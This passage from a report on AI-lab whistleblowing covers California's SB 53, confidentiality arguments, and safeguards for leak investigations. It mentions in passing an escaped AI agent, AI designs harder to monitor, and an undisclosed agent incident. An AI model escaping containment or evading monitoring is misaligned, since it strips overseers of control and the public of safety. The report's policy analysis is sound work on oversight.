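| Regulator or attorney general | As above, with trade-secret immunity for suspected lawbreaking | As above |
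| Outside safety researcher | Usually no specific protection | Usually none, unless the conditions for going public apply |
| Journalist | Usually no specific protection | Protected only under the conditions for going public |
| Competitor or foreign spy | None | None |

On the public facts, SB 53 would be little help to Korbak because METR is not a government authority. In any case, he defends his conversations with METR as authorised rather than as whistleblowing.

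Another gap concerns dangers that are serious but neither illegal nor catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They say it is unclear whether existing law would protect that employee. SB 53 might not, because a break-in at one company could fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most other state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception.

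A lab will also discourage reports if its contracts forbid employees to criticise it, however carefully it investigates leaks. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

### The labs' case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to control disclosure even by well-meaning staff. The results of a test of whether a model will help with weapons may include the questions that got dangerous answers, and a report on an escaped AI agent may describe an unfixed security hole. A journalist or small research group may be easier to hack than the lab. Intelligence officers could also pose as reporters or safety researchers.

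Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of an article by The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

These arguments justify strict rules on what leaves the lab and who receives it. They are much weaker grounds for punishing someone like Marsh, who can tell an official that the model failed a test without sending the dangerous answers. They are also weaker if the company has a record of hiding problems. Koch writes that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one incident involving its agents for weeks, until outside investigators found it. If officials and the public learn of dangers only through leaks, some employees will reasonably decide to leak.

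### Safeguards for an investigation

There seems to be no published test of how well safeguards prevent retaliation at AI labs, so a lab has to judge them by how they would work in cases like these. The easiest to adopt is a written rule on talking to outside researchers, which Korbak and colleagues also request. It should name the organisations staff may talk to, the information they may share and the person who approves exceptions.

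A separate reporting channel gives staff an alternative to leaking. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to offer covered staff an anonymous channel and update them monthly on any investigation. But a form filled in on a work laptop isn't anonymous if the laptop has monitoring software that records keystrokes. An outside organisation should run the channel, and staff should be able to use it from their own phones. The lab should also open it to contractors and to staff SB 53 doesn't cover.

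The lab should exclude certain communications from leak searches, including messages to regulators, legislators, the reporting channel and employees' own lawyers. This does little harm to security, because a spy gains nothing by sending files to the attorney general. The rule against moving model weights to unapproved destinations should still apply to every address, since nobody needs to send the weights to report a danger. Exclusions can't protect Pike in the same way, because the lab may have a legitimate reason to look for a leak to the press.

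Before a search begins, an investigator should state in writing what leaked, what harm it could do, and which accounts and dates the search will cover. A lawyer should then consider whether the law might protect the disclosure. If the lab's lawyers are also defending it against a complaint by the suspected employee, they have a conflict of interest, and an outside lawyer should decide instead.

The log of investigators' own activity should include every question they put to a leak-tracing model and every answer they receive. If a manager asked the model which employees had criticised a product launch, the question would remain on record. The record deters misuse only if someone outside the security team regularly reads the log.

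Independent review matters most before a dismissal. The lab can suspend the employee's access, while keeping them on full pay, until a reviewer who does not report to the executives involved has examined the evidence. The reviewer should see the policy in force at the time, exactly what the employee shared, any safety concerns they had raised, and how the lab treated others who did the same. Before the OpenAI dispute became public, such a reviewer could have tested the claim that the rules were unclear.

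A lab could publish how many leak investigations it opens each year and how many of them involve people who had previously raised safety concerns. A high share would give the board a reason to examine those cases, though it would not prove retaliation, because safety staff handle a lot of sensitive material.
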